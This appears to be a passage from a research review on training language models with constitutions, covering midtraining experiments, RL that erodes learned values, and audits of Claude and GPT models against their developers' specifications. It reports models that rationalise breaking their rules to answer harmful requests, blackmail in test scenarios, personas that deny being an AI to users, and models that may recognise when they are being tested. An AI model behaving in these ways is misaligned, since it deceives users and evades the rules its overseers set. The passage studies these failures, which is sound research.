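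For example, suppose crew A has had five voyages and asks for 100 coins, while crew B has had two and asks for 150. The charter favours B, but A is cheaper. If B asked for 90 coins, B would also be cheaper, so a training example that chose B wouldn't show whether the reason was the charter or the price.

Baines and colleagues first checked that documents could determine what a model learns from such ambiguous examples. After midtraining on the charter and fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of cases where the motives conflicted. A copy midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew in 92% of such cases. They trained all the weights during midtraining, so the effect doesn't depend on using LoRA at that stage.

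They then fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two, which appeared only in the midtraining documents. Control models had been trained on unrelated documents.

| Model | Undemonstrated clauses, control | Undemonstrated clauses, charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 37% |

Both kinds of model followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the documents made no difference there. The documents helped with the other two clauses, but even the better model followed those only about half the time. Some documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and replacing the examples with general descriptions reduced the benefit.

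A second experiment used "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with a double semicolon. During fine-tuning on four of its rules, models of every size got worse at following four others that they had only read about. This suggests that training a model to follow some of a document's rules can make it worse at following the rest.

The motives were also fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Similarly, the guard LPG named the right rule without applying it.

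These are simple settings, mostly with one training run each, and AI companies may have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues report more encouraging results with a real constitution. Training a Claude model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss the test scenarios.

They also found that models with better recall of the constitution behaved better, and infer that the models had partly internalised it. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could have improved both recall and behaviour. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

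### What later training does to the constitution

Developers usually follow such training with a lot of RL, and studies disagree about what remains of its effects. They probably disagree largely because their RL rewarded different things. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

| Study | Behaviour rewarded in RL | Effect of the earlier training |
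|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | harmlessness | lasts, and adds to the gains from RL |
| OpenAI | correct reasoning and code | mostly disappears outside situations like those in the documents |
| Baines and colleagues | choices that fit both motives | almost disappears when the model doesn't reason |
| Khursheed and colleagues | breaking a rule | slows the new behaviour but doesn't prevent it |

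OpenAI's experiment is weak evidence about constitutions because its 230,000 documents described AIs behaving well or badly in fictional scenarios, not the company's Model Spec. The experiment did test compliance with the Model Spec, but models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly. OpenAI also left out safety training, which might have preserved the effect.

RL can teach generally good behaviour by rewarding it. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in domains that the training did not cover.

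Khursheed and colleagues ran the harshest test, rewarding models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of RL, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%, while models trained on a constitution had reached 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were almost the same. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

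The constitution did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for instance by calling a home-made blade "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same RL, did so in 34% of its harmful answers. The constitution-trained models could still discuss their rules, but used that knowledge to justify breaking them.

### Auditing models against their own constitutions

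An audit can test far more of a constitution than these experiments do. *SpecEval* automated auditing by extracting statements from developers' specifications, generating prompts to test them and using language models as judges. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and added long conversations in which an automated auditor pressures the model.

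The auditor invented a scenario for each statement, played the user and supplied any tool results. A second method searched for failures that a single message could provoke. The researchers then checked suspicious conversations against the relevant document. The table gives the share of conversations with a confirmed violation of the developer's own document.

| Claude model | Violations | GPT model | Violations |
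|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | GPT-5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | GPT-5.1 | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | | |

Both families improved a lot, but small differences mean little. Sonnet 4.6's 2.0% represents four conversations out of 205.

Jakkli and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains come from training on the specifications, better training in general, or models recognising that they are being tested. The timing gives some reason for this caution. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, but 7.7 of the 13 points of improvement had already occurred by the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

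Results for other companies' models partly support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.2 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of conversations and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 12.4%, so general ability doesn't produce all the behaviour the constitution requires. But on OpenAI's spec, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had a violation rate of 5.6%, close to GPT-5's 5.1%. Another developer's model can apparently comply with most of OpenAI's spec because the spec resembles what other developers want.

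*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test designed to reduce this problem. Each of its 678 questions offers four actions that should all look defensible to someone who hasn't read the constitution, but only one fits it. Each of the other three violates a specific article but comes with a plausible ethical justification, so general good behaviour should help less in choosing the right one.

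Many of the remaining violations in the audit occurred where instructions conflicted. For example, businesses that deploy a model can give it a human name and personality, and some models then denied being an AI to users who sincerely asked. The constitution forbids that denial but also tells the model to follow most of a business's instructions. As with the rubrics that didn't rank their criteria, these violations may reflect an unclear document as well as poor training.

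### Handing the model a different constitution

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to follow one constitution can follow another in its prompt, and a search for a direct test found none. The audit of Claude against OpenAI's spec isn't such a test, because Claude wasn't given the spec. Training on the first constitution might help by giving the model practice in applying principles to cases, or hinder by leaving it with habits it can't switch off.

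*MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four constitutions for medical ethics. The constitutions changed the models' scores on patient autonomy and justice more than their scores on beneficence (the duty to do good), which were already high. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of any constitution the models had already learned in training, and the developers trained their models differently in many other ways.

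Two results give indirect evidence of interference. When Khursheed and colleagues put the original constitution back in the prompt after the harmful RL, the rate of harmful answers didn't return close to its earlier level. The later training had more influence than either the prompt or the models' earlier training on the same constitution. In Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues' work on safety policies, GPT-4o without safety training gave more helpful answers within unseen policies than the ordinary version, but broke those policies far more often. Built-in rules seem to help a model obey a strict policy and make it harder to follow a permissive one, although safety training isn't the same as learning a constitution.

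Li and colleagues' cheese models would be well suited to testing directly whether a spec absorbed in midtraining helps or hinders a model in following a different spec in its prompt. An experimenter could give the affordability model the America spec, give the America model the affordability spec, and give each spec separately to a third model that had never been midtrained. The experimenter could then compare how well each midtrained model and the third model follow the same prompted spec on questions where the two specs disagree.
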